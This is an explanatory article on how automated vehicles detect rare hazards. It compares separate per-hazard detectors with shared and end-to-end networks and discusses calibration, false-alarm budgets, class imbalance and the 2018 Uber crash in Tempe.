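# Separate hazard detectors or one integrated network: how automated vehicles perceive rare and unfamiliar things

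## What is a per-hazard detector, and what are the alternatives?

An automated vehicle drives itself for some or all of a journey. Its perception software uses the raw output of cameras and other sensors to work out what surrounds the vehicle and where those things are heading. Most of this software now consists of neural networks, which are programs that learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules. Networks tend to do well on whatever resembles their training examples, but vehicles keep encountering things that do not, such as a mattress in the lane, a flooded underpass, or a school bus unloading in a downpour. Engineers call this large set of individually rare objects and situations the long tail.

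Developers can handle rare hazards in two broad ways. One is to build a per-hazard detector for each class of hazard. A detector is a program that reports what is present in the sensor data and where, and engineers train, tune and release each per-hazard detector separately. The other way is to train an integrated network, whose internal features serve many classes at once, in the hope that examples of one hazard help it detect the others. Most automated vehicles on the road use some mixture of the two.

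### From sensor data to a driving decision

Suppose an automated car is approaching a school bus that has stopped on a two-lane street in heavy rain to let children off. The bus's red lamps are flashing, and traffic law across the United States requires the cars behind it to stop.

Its cameras record colour and texture, so the yellow paint and red lamps show up only in their images. Its lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points that traces the shape of the bus. Its radar does something similar with radio waves, in less detail, but also measures speed directly. Pandharipande, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Sensing and Machine Learning for Automotive Perception*, rate cameras and lidar as vulnerable to rain, snow and fog, and radar as robust. So in the rain, the car has good evidence that something large is standing still ahead, but weaker evidence that it is a school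 bus.

Perception software traditionally processes this data in three stages: detection, tracking and prediction (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, *To New Beginnings*, 2025). Detection draws a box around the bus in each frame and attaches a class label. Tracking links the boxes from successive frames under one identity number, so the software has a record that this bus slowed down and then stopped. Prediction forecasts where the bus and everyone near it will be over the next several seconds. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes two modules that follow, planning, which chooses a safe path, and control, which converts the path into steering, throttle and braking.

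Errors in one stage of this chain affect the later stages. If spray hides the bus for half a second, tracking may drop it and start a new track with no history, which leaves prediction with less information. The hand-over between stages also loses information, even when every stage works. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, points out that a detection module typically passes on a box and a class label without the context of the scene. A planner that receives only "bus, stationary" might reasonably overtake, even though the report is correct. The car has to stop because of the state of the bus's lamps, so some part of the system must pass that information on.

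### The range of designs

A per-hazard detector is a separate network for one kind of hazard. A school-bus detector, for example, has its own training images, reporting threshold and release schedule, and shares nothing with the pedestrian detector that detects the children near the bus. The robotaxi company Waymo describes the industry's early modules in roughly these terms in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

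A more economical arrangement splits the network in two. A backbone turns raw sensor data into features, and several smaller heads each turn those features into one kind of output. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Class-balanced Grouping and Sampling for Point Cloud 3D Object Detection*, won a competition this way on nuScenes, a public collection of labelled driving recordings. *Structure Aware and Class Balanced 3D Object Detection on nuScenes Dataset* (2022) spells out the grouping. Ten classes go into six groups: buses share a group with trailers, trucks with construction vehicles, motorcycles with bicycles, pedestrians with traffic cones, while barriers and cars each stand alone. Objects of similar shape or size share features, so examples of one can make up for a shortage of the other. Cars stay apart because they make up 43.7% of the dataset and would dominate any group they joined.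 (None of the ten classes is "school bus".)

*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) gives every class its own head but shrinks that head to a single linear layer, a weighted sum of the backbone's features. The result is hardly a set of per-hazard detectors, since the backbone does nearly all the processing and learns from every class together. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) also drops the groups and puts all classes into one large head, which is about as close as published work comes to a plain multi-class detector.

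All of these designs differ only within the detection stage. Unified perception merges whole stages, and Stratil and colleagues classify its variants by which stages they merge. Early unified perception joins detection and tracking, late unified perception joins tracking and prediction, and full unified perception joins all three. They use the term end-to-end perception for designs that also include localisation, the vehicle's estimate of its own position.

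Their taxonomy also classifies designs by how they track objects over time and by what one part of the network passes to the next. With explicit tracking, the bus keeps an identity number from frame to frame. With implicit tracking, the network carries a memory of the scene forward without making a hard match between the bus in this frame and the bus in the last. Boxes passed between parts of the network are easy for people to inspect, but they reduce rich features to a few numbers. They also tend to obstruct joint training, which sends error signals backwards through the network, because a hard choice between two candidate boxes has no useful slope for the signal to follow. Passing the features directly avoids both problems and could let a trace of the flashing lamps reach the prediction stage, but engineers can no longer read what was passed.

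An end-to-end driving network takes in sensor data and outputs a path or control commands. Kapse describes an early example, ALVINN, a 1989 system that fed a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and an 8-by-32 laser range image into a hidden layer of 29 units. The network output a steering curve without naming any objects.

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) divides modern end-to-end networks into those that skip intermediate perception and those that learn object detection, depth estimation or future occupancy (which space will be filled) as side tasks. Stratil and colleagues write that end-to-end systems lose their explicit perception outputs, which seems right for the first kind but too strong for the second. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) calls the term "end-to-end" overloaded and ties it to training a network's parts together for the final driving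 behaviour. In that sense, an end-to-end network may well contain a bus detector with readable output, provided the detector and the planner are trained together.

The practical differences show up when a developer decides to cover a new hazard class:

| Design | What the hazard classes share | What adding school buses takes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate network per hazard | Only the sensors and the computer | One more network, with its own data and tests |
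| Shared backbone, head per class or group | The backbone | A new or larger head, and a retrained backbone if its features do not suit the class |
| One multi-class detector | Backbone and head | New labels and a retrained detector |
| Unified perception | The detector plus tracking, prediction or both, or (in the late form) tracking and prediction only | Labels for boxes, tracks or future paths, depending on the stages merged, and a retrained module |
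| End-to-end driving network | Everything up to the driving path | Recorded drives past school buses and a retrained network, with object labels optional |

### Other ways to divide the work

A system can contain many networks without assigning each one to a hazard. Washabaugh's *How Do Self-Driving Cars Make Decisions?* lists several networks from an older set by the chip maker NVIDIA. DriveNet finds cars, pedestrians, traffic lights and signs. LightNet reads the colour of a light, SignNet reads the type of a sign, and WaitNet finds intersections and other places where the vehicle must wait. ClearSightNet estimates how badly rain, fog or direct sun is limiting the cameras.

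Most of these networks are not per-hazard detectors. DriveNet covers several hazard classes, and ClearSightNet monitors the cameras' view. According to NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, WaitNet also draws the boxes around lights and signs, and LightNet and SignNet then classify the contents, so the work is divided by task. NVIDIA's *Pixel-Perfect Perception* describes a multi-task network that labels every pixel of an image and runs alongside many other networks, so the collection of specialised networks includes an integrated one.

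Engineers can also divide detection by sensor. Pandharipande and colleagues distinguish late fusion, which processes each sensor's data separately and then merges the results, from early fusion, which merges nearly raw data, and from mid-level schemes that combine the two. A car with late fusion might run three detectors, each detecting every class. Engineers can also specialise detectors by weather. The same review covers a general object detector adapted to rain and a family of pedestrian detectors for haze, which are specialised by both hazard and weather.

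In the literature, "modular" nearly always refers to the stages of the pipeline. Kapse reports that modular systems are easier to debug and that end-to-end learning depends on large datasets, but neither finding shows whether the perception module should hold one network or twenty.

### Four ways the road can differ from the training data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. It comes in several forms, and a design that handles one may fail on another. Below, *x* stands for the sensor data and *y* for the correct label.

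**Changed conditions** (covariate shift) make the inputs look different but leave the right answers the same, so *p(x)* changes while *p(y|x)* does not. For example, a school bus looks different in heavy rain, but the correct label is still "school bus". *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes two such cases, a network trained on daytime images that now runs at night and rain heavier than the designers planned for.

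The frequencies of the classes can change while each class looks the same, so *p(y)* changes and *p(x|y)* does not. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this as label shift. A network learns the frequencies in its training data and relies on them when the evidence is poor. Suppose a school bus is three times as likely as a lorry to produce a certain blurred yellow shape. If the training data held one school bus per hundred lorries, the odds of a bus are 3 to 100, and the network should put the chance at about 3%. Outside a school at closing time, with one bus for every two lorries, it should put the chance at 60% for the same shape.

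**Novel classes.** The object belongs to a kind that has no label in the training data. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) calls this semantic shift. A Chinese traffic sign in front of a car developed for the European market would count. A rare European sign with a handful of training images would not: it has a label, and the trouble is that the network may have learned it badly. (Usage varies here. Hodge and colleagues put the arrival of a new class under "label shift", together with changes in frequency.)

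**New combinations of familiar parts** are cases whose attributes all appeared in training, but never together. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) defines this compositional shift by two conditions. The way each combination of attributes produces an image stays the same, and the test contains combinations that were missing from training but no new attributes. In the paper's running example, the training photographs show landbirds on land, landbirds on water and waterbirds on water, while waterbirds on land appear only in the test. On the road, the training data might include lorries in dry weather, lorries in rain and school buses in dry weather, and the test would be a school bus in rain. Success on such cases is called compositional generalisation. If the training images included a few school buses in rain, the problem would be rarity instead, which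 researchers have studied far more.

Real changes in a car's surroundings rarely fall into just one category. Hodge and colleagues mention a car built for American roads and imported to Britain, where vehicle types, weather and road layout all differ. They classify this as changed conditions, but it could plausibly involve all four categories.

### Counting hits and misses

Suppose a test drive passes 100 real hazards. The detector finds 90 of them and also reports 10 hazards that are not there, which are called false alarms. Its detection rate, which papers call recall (unrelated to vehicle recalls), is 90 out of 100 hazards, or 90%. Its precision, the share of its reports that are correct, is 90 out of 100 reports, also 90%.

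Both figures depend on how confident the detector must be before it makes a report. A lower threshold finds more hazards and usually raises more false alarms. Average precision sums up the whole trade-off in one number. Rank the 100 reports from most to least confident, and at each correct report note the precision of the list down to that point. Then average over all 100 hazards, with a zero for each of the 10 missed ones. If the false alarms all sit at the bottom of the ranking, precision is perfect at every correct report and average precision is 0.90. If they all sit at the top, it falls to

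$$\frac{1}{100}\sum_{k=1}^{90}\frac{k}{k+10}\approx 0.67$$

with the same hits and the same false alarms. (Benchmarks smooth the curve in different ways, so scores from two of them are not interchangeable.) Papers usually average again over classes and report mean average precision, in which a poor score on one rare class can disappear behind good scores on the rest.

None of these figures measures safety directly. Pandharipande and colleagues note that missing a nearby pedestrian matters more than missing a distant one, but standard scores count both misses equally. They also show a case where the bounding box with the better overlap score leaves part of the object uncovered, and a planner would treat that part as empty road.

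### Why comparisons need equal terms

Suppose a developer replaces twenty per-hazard detectors with one integrated network, and the detection rate for school buses rises from 80% to 90%. The integrated design may have caused the improvement, but the new network probably also trained on more recordings, and it may use lidar where the old detector had only a camera. Computing power is another confounder, because all the networks have to run in real time on the car's computer, and twenty detectors must share capacity that one network could use alone.

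Published results make it hard to isolate the effect of a detector's design. Stratil and colleagues collected tracking scores for early unified designs on nuScenes, and the weakest entry with lidar (0.574) beat the best camera-only entry (0.554). They don't rank the designs, because certain designs go with certain sensors. Even a comparison within one paper can change several things at once. The single large head in *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* has 512 filters, against 384 across the six heads of the standard grouped arrangement, and it also omits a clean-up step that deletes overlapping boxes of different classes. Its advantage over grouped heads may come from sharing one head across all classes, from the extra filters or from omitting the clean-up step.

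A clean test would give both designs the same recordings, labels, sensors and total computing power, and vary only what the hazard classes share. Stratil and colleagues report that no one has yet systematically compared modular, unified and end-to-end perception, so for now much of the evidence has to come from narrower experiments that control some of these factors.

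## How does a set of separate detectors work, and where does it break?

To build a separate detector for school buses, engineers collect recordings of school buses on as many streets and in as many kinds of weather as they can find, and draw a labelled box around each bus. They train a network to tell the boxed buses from everything else, and choose the score above which it reports a bus. Then they do the same for the next hazard. In the car, another program merges the reports from all the detectors into one list of objects and passes it to tracking and planning.

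### Training one detector against everything else

Early lidar research came close to this approach. Three lidar detectors from 2017 and 2018 each used one network for cars and another for both pedestrians and cyclists on KITTI, a public set of driving recordings with labels for all three. *PointPillars* (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) calls this split standard practice in the literature.

Most of the reasons relate to size. *VoxelNet* (2017) searches for cars up to 70.4 m ahead but for people only up to 48 m, because lidar returns from people become too sparse beyond that. It keeps more laser points per small block of space for people (up to 45, against 35 for cars) and searches for them at a finer resolution. *SECOND* (2018) uses the same settings. Lang and colleagues tried grid cells between 12 and 28 cm wide. Coarser cells made detection faster and left accuracy on cars about the same,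 but reduced accuracy on pedestrians and cyclists. A developer with separate networks can therefore run the car network on a coarser, faster grid and use the fine grid only for people.

"Everything else" is a very large class. *SECOND* lays about 70,000 template boxes over each lidar scan, and each real object matches only four to six of them. With five cars in view, that makes about 25 positive examples against 70,000 negative ones, and a network could score well in training by answering "background" every time. SECOND avoids this with a training penalty called focal loss,

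$$-\alpha\,(1-p)^2\log p$$

where *p* is the probability that the network gives to the right answer and α is a fixed weight. For an easy background box with *p* = 0.99, the factor (1 − *p*)² is 0.0001. For a doubtful box with *p* = 0.5 it is 0.25, so the doubtful boxes dominate training.

The detector also needs enough positive examples. SECOND cuts labelled objects out of their scans and pastes them into other scans, discarding any that collide with something already there. Lang and colleagues adopted the method, pasting 15 cars, 8 cyclists and no pedestrians into each scan. They also found that shifting and rotating the labelled boxes more heavily, a common way to stretch scarce data, made pedestrian detection much worse. This supports choosing the data separately for each hazard, but that doesn't necessarily require separate networks, since they used the different pedestrian and cyclist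 numbers to train a single network on both classes.

A small detector is also quick to retrain. SECOND's larger car network took 19 hours to train on a single graphics card. If a school-bus detector misses buses in rain, engineers can add rainy examples and retrain it without changing the pedestrian detector's output. They can then test the new version against the old one.

A narrower job may also be easier to learn. A paper on model cars in the symposium volume *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a network trained on 15 classes and reports considerably higher accuracy with fewer classes. A network that detected only road crossings reached an accuracy of 0.987. This is weak evidence about rare hazards on real roads, and the result may be partly because the cars' graphics card could run only a small network.

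### Merging the reports

The detectors' scores are not automatically comparable. A score of 0.9 from the school-bus detector may correspond to a quite different chance of being right than 0.9 from the lorry detector, because each network learned from its own examples. *Detect2Rank* (2014) and *Fast detection of multiple objects in traffic scenes* (2015) both calibrate the scores before merging them, by passing each detector's raw score through a curve fitted to that detector.

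One simple version divides the raw score *s* by a constant τ, called a temperature, before converting it to a number between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s/\tau}}$$

Suppose the lorry detector gives a shape a raw score of 4 and the school-bus detector gives it 3. Without calibration (τ = 1 for both), these become 0.98 and 0.95, and the system labels the shape a lorry. If validation data show that the lorry detector is overconfident and its τ should be 2, its score drops to 0.88 and the system labels the shape a school bus instead.

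*Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* tunes τ separately for each class to get the best average precision on validation data. The aim is to make scores comparable, not to turn them into true probabilities. For a hazard with a dozen validation examples, any choice of τ can only be rough.

Even with calibrated scores, the system needs a rule for overlapping boxes. The usual clean-up step deletes the lower-scoring box. But if a child is standing in front of the bus, both boxes may be correct, and the deleted one could be the child's. *Fast detection of multiple objects in traffic scenes* applies the clean-up only between boxes of the same class for this kind of reason. That keeps the child, but it also keeps both "lorry" and "school bus" for the same vehicle, so a later rule has to choose between them.

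Systems that divide the work by sensor have a natural rule for resolving disagreements. When the camera and lidar detectors disagree about a label, *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* takes the label from the camera and the 3D box from the lidar, since cameras are better at telling classes apart. Per-hazard detectors have no similar rule, because neither the bus detector nor the lorry detector is more reliable in general.

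Merging works better when two detectors look for the same hazard. *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling* (2021) combines a colour-camera and a thermal-camera pedestrian detector, both of which mistook some statues for pedestrians. Keeping the higher of the two scores preserves the mistake. Probabilistic merging instead multiplies the odds, assuming that the detectors' errors are independent. If the prior probability of a pedestrian is 50%, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 mean odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 4. Their product is 9 to 4, or a merged score of 0.69. Two scores of 0.9 merge to 0.99. The paper conjectures that its two sets of scores were already comparable because the detectors shared an architecture, a set of labels and a training penalty. A system with only one detector per hazard has no second score to merge.

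This limits the independence that makes separate detectors attractive. Retraining the school-bus detector doesn't change the other networks, but it does change the scores that are compared with theirs. Engineers then need to recalibrate the detector and check the merged list again. With twenty detectors, any of 190 pairs could in principle report the same object.

### The false-alarm budget

Suppose each of 20 detectors raises one false alarm per 1,000 km. Together they raise about 20 per 1,000 km, or one every 50 km (slightly fewer if two detectors sometimes react to the same thing). To keep the whole car to at most one false alarm per 1,000 km, each detector may raise only one per 20,000 km. Without more accurate detectors, engineers would have to raise the reporting threshold, and the car would miss more real hazards.

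How many more depends on how well the scores separate hazards from harmless objects. As a rough model, suppose that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and that each detector scores 1,000 harmless objects per kilometre. One false alarm per 1,000 km is then one in a million objects, which puts the threshold 4.75 standard deviations above the average harmless object. A detector that finds 90% of real hazards at that threshold must have its hazard curve centred at 6.03. One false alarm per 20,000 km moves the threshold to 5.33, and the detection rate becomes

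$$\Phi(6.03-5.33)\approx 0.76$$

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. So the stricter budget costs this detector about 14 percentage points. One that started at 99% would fall only to 96%, while one that started at 50% would fall to about 28%. Real scores won't follow these curves exactly, but the pattern is unwelcome, because detectors for rare hazards, with few training examples, are likely to be the weak ones.

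Rarity also makes false alarms matter more. If a car meets a mattress in its lane once per 20,000 km, a mattress detector with a 90% detection rate and one false alarm per 1,000 km will average 0.9 correct reports and 20 false ones over that distance. Only about 4% of its reports would be correct, so a planner that braked hard for every report would nearly always brake unnecessarily.

A developer can reduce this problem by giving the pedestrian detector a larger share of the budget than the mattress detector, requiring a report to persist over several frames, or ignoring reports from outside the car's path. An integrated network that reports 20 classes also has to share one budget among them. It may have an advantage if learning the classes together makes its scores distinguish them better, but the arithmetic alone doesn't show that it will.

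### Missing detectors and growing costs

If the designers didn't list a hazard, the system has no detector for it. If an unlisted object, such as a mattress, appears in the background of the training recordings, every existing detector also learns to reject it. A single network with a fixed list of classes has much the same gap. Closing it requires a detector that looks for occupied space without having to classify what is there.

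Computing time grows with the number of detectors. Lang and colleagues measured 16.2 ms per lidar scan for their car network on a desktop graphics card, and their pedestrian and cyclist network ran at a similar speed. Running twenty such networks one after another would take 324 ms, but a lidar that scans 20 times a second allows only 50 ms per scan. Preparing the data once for all the networks would not help enough, since the backbone and detection head alone take 7.7 ms per network, or 154 ms for twenty. Newer chips are much faster and a single-hazard network could be smaller, but these timings cover only the roughly 10% of lidar points that fall within the front camera's view.

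*Can we unify monocular detectors for autonomous driving* (2016) describes a separate classifier for each category of vehicle as desirable but unrealistic because of the computing it would need. It also finds no particular reason to keep a separate road detector, since a general network that labelled every pixel already found the road more accurately. Computing also limited the model cars in *Artificial Intelligence*, whose single graphics card could not run several networks at once, even though the narrower networks were more accurate.

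### A mixed design at Motional

The robotaxi developer Motional keeps some of the specialisation without using a full network for each hazard. Buehler (2023), in *Second-Stage Vision Adds Needed Context to Unique Scenarios*, describes a system that starts with two general detectors running in parallel, one using lidar, radar and cameras and the other using cameras alone. A tracker links their detections over time. The system crops each tracked object from the last several camera frames and sends the crops to a second-stage network. This network has one backbone and several independent heads for narrow tasks, such as detecting whether a vehicle has flashing lights or whether a person is directing traffic.

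When a police car comes up fast from behind, the first stage can detect a car and its speed. The second stage can pick out the markings and blue lights, so the robotaxi can pull over. For training, Motional shows the network rare classes such as fire engines more often than they occur on the road. It also looks for images on which the network's predictions are uncertain, has people label them, and retrains the network.

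This arrangement avoids much of the merging problem. The heads only describe objects already on the list, so an error in a head can mislabel a car but cannot add one that isn't there. A false "police car" label could still make the robotaxi pull over unnecessarily. The heads are also not fully independent, because retraining their shared backbone can change all of their outputs. An object that both first-stage detectors miss never reaches the second stage. Buehler gives no figures for how much the second stage improves detection.

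### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the system first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and kept detecting her until the crash, but did not predict that she would walk into the car's path.

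Uber's software combined radar, lidar and camera data to label each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from two things: its previous positions and a typical goal for its label. Something labelled a vehicle, for instance, would normally carry on along its lane. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the previous positions. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. The NTSB's timeline shows how these rules played out:

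| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, because the label is new |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Stationary after each switch, along the left lane when the label holds |
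| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, because the label is new |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, on a collision course |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It then delayed braking for one second, during which the SUV travelled about 19 m. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, the software sounded an alert and planned only a gradual slowdown, because the braking it was allowed to use could no longer prevent the collision. The human operator had been looking down until about a second before impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

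The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to a design that did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. But the software could predict such a crossing from a person's measured speed if it kept labelling that person a pedestrian.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's previous positions when its label changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a version from September 2018. That version labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 m, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. It also included other changes, and Uber ran the test itself, so the result doesn't show how much the retained history contributed.

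The crash is strong evidence against making an object's history depend on its label. The software had several seconds of detections of someone crossing the road, but it repeatedly discarded the history that would have shown the movement. A single multi-class detector whose labels kept changing would cause the same failure if the tracker followed the same rule.

This case is much weaker evidence against separate detectors. The NTSB describes one perception process that fused three sensors, and does not say whether each class had its own network. Separate detectors could plausibly make the labels less stable, since a pedestrian detector and a bicycle detector might both detect a person pushing a bicycle, and a small change in either score could change the label. But training the classes together does not remove the confusion. Lang and colleagues found that their shared network for pedestrians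 and cyclists commonly mistook one for the other.

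## What does sharing one network do to rare hazard classes?

A separate school-bus detector learns about school buses only from images of them, while a shared backbone also learns from lorries, city buses and cars, which have wheels, windows and lamps too. How much this helps depends on how few examples the rare class has and how much training on the common classes interferes with learning the rare one.

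### How few examples there are

For *SearchAD*, Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) combined 423,798 images from eleven public driving datasets and had annotators check every one for 90 rare classes, including firefighters, wheelchairs, donkeys and warning triangles. Each of the 30 rarest classes appears in fewer than 250 of the 344,966 training and validation images, and some appear in fewer than 50. Several of the datasets contain successive video frames, so 50 images may show far fewer than 50 different objects.

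More recordings would help, but someone has to find the rare objects in them. Embacher and colleagues had eight models search the images from a text description, and the best reached a mean average precision of only 14.27%. Small objects were the hardest. One model, BLIP-2, scored 13.51% on the largest third of objects and 1.45% on the smallest third. (These are search scores, so they don't show how well a detector trained on the same images would do.)

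*Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* measures class imbalance in detection datasets by dividing the number of labelled objects in the largest class by the number in the smallest. The ratio is 1,670 for nuScenes and 2,500 for Argoverse 2, both public sets of driving recordings, compared with 500 and 1,000 for two standard test sets in research on unbalanced image classification.

### How the classes train one backbone

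During training, a loss *L* measures the network's error on each class or task. A shared network minimises a weighted sum of these losses:

$$L_{\text{total}}=\sum_i w_i L_i$$

Nie, Zhou and Gu (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Frequency-Aware Task Weighting for YOLOv8-Based Unified Driving Perception*, use this standard form for a network that finds objects, drivable road and lane markings, and it works the same way for hazard classes. Each loss has a gradient, a list with one number per adjustable parameter, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters θ a small distance η against the weighted sum of the gradients:

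$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\sum_i w_i g_i$$

Each head receives only the gradient of its own class, but the backbone receives all of them. If a developer simply averages the loss over all labelled objects, each class's weight is in effect its share of the objects. The largest class in nuScenes would then outweigh the smallest by 1,670 to 1. (Focal loss and similar adjustments change the exact ratio.)

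A rare class can still reuse much of what the network learns from common classes. A backbone trained on thousands of lorries and city buses has features for large boxy vehicles, wheels and lit lamps before it is trained on any school buses. If it supplies 512 features, a linear school-bus head has only 513 numbers to fit, one multiplier per feature and a constant. Fifty images might be enough for that, but they are very few for fitting the millions of parameters in a whole network.

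The harm comes when two classes need opposite changes to the same parameters. Lorries come in every colour, so training on lorries could push the backbone to ignore colour, while the school-bus head needs to know that the bus is yellow. The cosine of the angle between the two gradients measures this:

$$\cos(g_c,g_r)=\frac{g_c\cdot g_r}{\lVert g_c\rVert\,\lVert g_r\rVert}$$

Two classes' gradients conflict when the cosine between them is negative. A small gradient descent step on one class's loss alone then lowers that loss and raises the other class's.

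Suppose a backbone has just two parameters. The common class's gradient is (1, 0) and the rare class's is (−0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, so the cosine is −0.6. For a small step, each class's loss changes by −η times the dot product of its own gradient and the combined one:

| Weights (common, rare) | Combined gradient | Common-class loss | Rare-class loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999, 0.001 | (0.9984, 0.0008) | Falls by 0.998η | Rises by 0.598η |
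| 0.5, 0.5 | (0.2, 0.4) | Falls by 0.2η | Falls by 0.2η |
| 0.3, 0.7 | (−0.12, 0.56) | Rises by 0.12η | Falls by 0.52η |

When the class weights are close to the classes' natural frequencies, the step makes the network worse at the rare class. With equal weights, both losses fall, but the common class improves only a fifth as fast. In this example, both losses fall only when the rare class has between 37.5% and 62.5% of the total weight.

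A conflict at one training step does not prove negative transfer, which is a lasting loss of performance caused by training classes together. A real backbone has millions of parameters, so later steps may reach values that suit both classes. The rare class might also do worse alone, because a network trained on 50 examples can memorise them. To show negative transfer, researchers have to train the same network with and without the other classes and compare the final scores.

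### Giving rare classes more influence

The simplest remedy is resampling, which trains the network on rare examples more often. If a class appears in 50 of SearchAD's 344,966 images, each of those 50 would have to be used about 70 times per pass through the data for the class to appear in 1% of the training images. The network would then train on the same few objects repeatedly and learn to overestimate how common the class is. If the true chance that some blurred shape is a wheelchair is 1%, showing wheelchairs 70 times too often in training would raise the network's estimate to 41% (odds of 70 to 99 instead of 1 to 99). The network would therefore report more wheelchairs, including many false alarms.

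*Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* tested a compromise that supplied extra rare examples for 15 passes through the data, then returned to the natural class frequencies for the last five. With CenterPoint, a lidar detector, average precision rose from 4.3% to 7.4% on classes with fewer than 5,000 labelled objects, but fell from 77.1% to 73.8% on classes with more than 50,000. With PointPillars, the same schedule lowered precision from 2.9% to 1.8% on the rare classes and from 66.4% to 54.4% on the common ones, so it doesn't reliably help even the rare classes.

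Raising a rare class's loss weight has the same average effect on the gradient as repeating its examples, without having to process the repeats. But an image with a weight of 1,000 occasionally causes a very large training step, and a wrong label on that image does correspondingly more damage.

Developers can also let the weights change during training. Nie and colleagues compared fixed weights, weights that the network learns from its own uncertainty, and a new rule that favours tasks whose loss has been changing smoothly. They trained six configurations on 18,000 street images, and the best configuration was different for objects, lanes and drivable road. Each ran only once, so chance may explain the differences, and these results are not a good reason to prefer any of the rules.

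PCGrad, one of the methods they review, changes the gradients instead of the weights, removing the part of each gradient that opposes another. In the two-parameter example, the common class's gradient becomes (0.64, 0.48), which is at right angles to the rare class's, so a small step along it barely changes the rare class's loss. The common class now improves only 64% as fast as before. Training also has to compute a separate gradient for every class.

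None of this adds new information about what wheelchairs look like. *VERIA* (2026) tries to add such information by generating rare objects, placing them in camera images and matching lidar data, and checking their appearance and geometry. It reports better detection of rare classes on nuScenes and on a dataset from the ride-hailing company Lyft, both with lidar alone and with several sensors. The benefit presumably depends on how closely the generated objects resemble the ones cars encounter.

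Balancing by class also misses rare objects inside common classes, such as an oddly shaped vehicle labelled simply "vehicle". A separate detector for vehicles would have the same problem, since it also treats all vehicles as one class. *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (2022) estimates how unusual each object's features are to choose which new data to label, and reports a 30.97% improvement on rare objects.

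### How much the heads should share

Another remedy is to give each group of classes its own head, which keeps cars from dominating the rarer classes. In 2019, Zhu and colleagues combined these grouped heads with balanced sampling and beat the PointPillars baseline by a large margin on every measure. They also changed the rest of the detector, so the result doesn't show how much the grouping contributed.

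*Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* later tested grouping more directly. It trained CenterPoint on the usual ten nuScenes classes and on a longer list of 18, each time with grouped heads and with one large head for everything. The average precision scores, in per cent, were:

| Class | 10 classes, grouped heads | 10 classes, one head | 18 classes, grouped heads | 18 classes, one head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
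| Car | 87.7 | 89.1 | 82.4 | 88.1 |
| Bus | 72.7 | 72.9 | 55.7 | 70.8 |
| Barrier | 70.7 | 70.8 | 62.0 | 72.4 |
| Emergency vehicle | – | – | 0.1 | 10.3 |
| Stroller | – | – | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Child | – | – | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean of all classes | 64.0 | 64.8 | 31.2 | 39.2 |

The two arrangements perform nearly equally with ten classes, but with 18 the single head does better on almost every class, common or rare. The single head also has more filters and a different clean-up step, so sharing may not explain all of the improvement.

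The drop for buses under grouped heads is harder to explain. The bus score fell by 17 points when the detector had to learn the longer class list, even though buses shared a head with trailers in both grouped versions. Scores for cars and barriers also fell, although each had its own head in both versions. The clean-up step works within each group, so it can't explain the falls for cars and barriers. These drops look like negative transfer through the shared backbone, which hurt common classes as well as rare ones. The paper attributes the weak result to a poor choice of groups. One group combined strollers, debris, emergency vehicles, scooter-like devices and objects that people push or pull, which have little in common. But the longer class list may also have changed the mix of training examples, and no experiment in the paper separates these causes.

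The opposite arrangement, a multi-layer head for every class, also did badly. The paper gives no scores for these heads but reports that they easily overfit rare classes, memorising the training examples instead of learning what the class looks like. A completely separate network has even more parameters to fit from the same few examples. The finding is therefore evidence against separate detectors for the rarest hazard classes, unless they start from a backbone already trained on other data.

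Sharing more labels helped a little. The detector learned to give each object three labels at once, such as "stroller", "pedestrian" and "object", so that strollers and adults trained some of the same outputs. The score rose from 4.3% to 8.7% for strollers and from 22.2% to 25.3% for construction workers, but stayed at 0.1% for children. The mean for the common classes also rose slightly. On Argoverse 2, the mean for the rarest group rose from 30.2% to 33.6%.

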